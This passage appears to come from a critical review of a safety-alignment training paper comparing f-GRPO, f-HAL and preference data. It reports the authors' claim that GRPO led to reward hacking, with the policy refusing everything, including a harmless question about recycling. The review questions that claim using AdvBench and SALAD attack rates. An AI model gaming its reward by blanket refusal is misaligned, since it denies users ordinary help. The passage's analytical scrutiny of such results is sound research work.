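Adding preference data to f-GRPO raised the mean score by 15 to 17 points. But the offline loss alone did almost as well as the combination on the larger model and slightly better on the smaller one, so most of the benefit seems to come from the preference data, not from combining it with f-GRPO.

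Haldar and colleagues attribute GRPO's low scores to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to refuse everything. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, while the f-HAL model answered. The larger model's scores do not fit this explanation well, because 62.2% of attacks on AdvBench and 66.5% on SALAD still succeeded after GRPO, which would not happen if the model refused everything. The benchmarks also did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.
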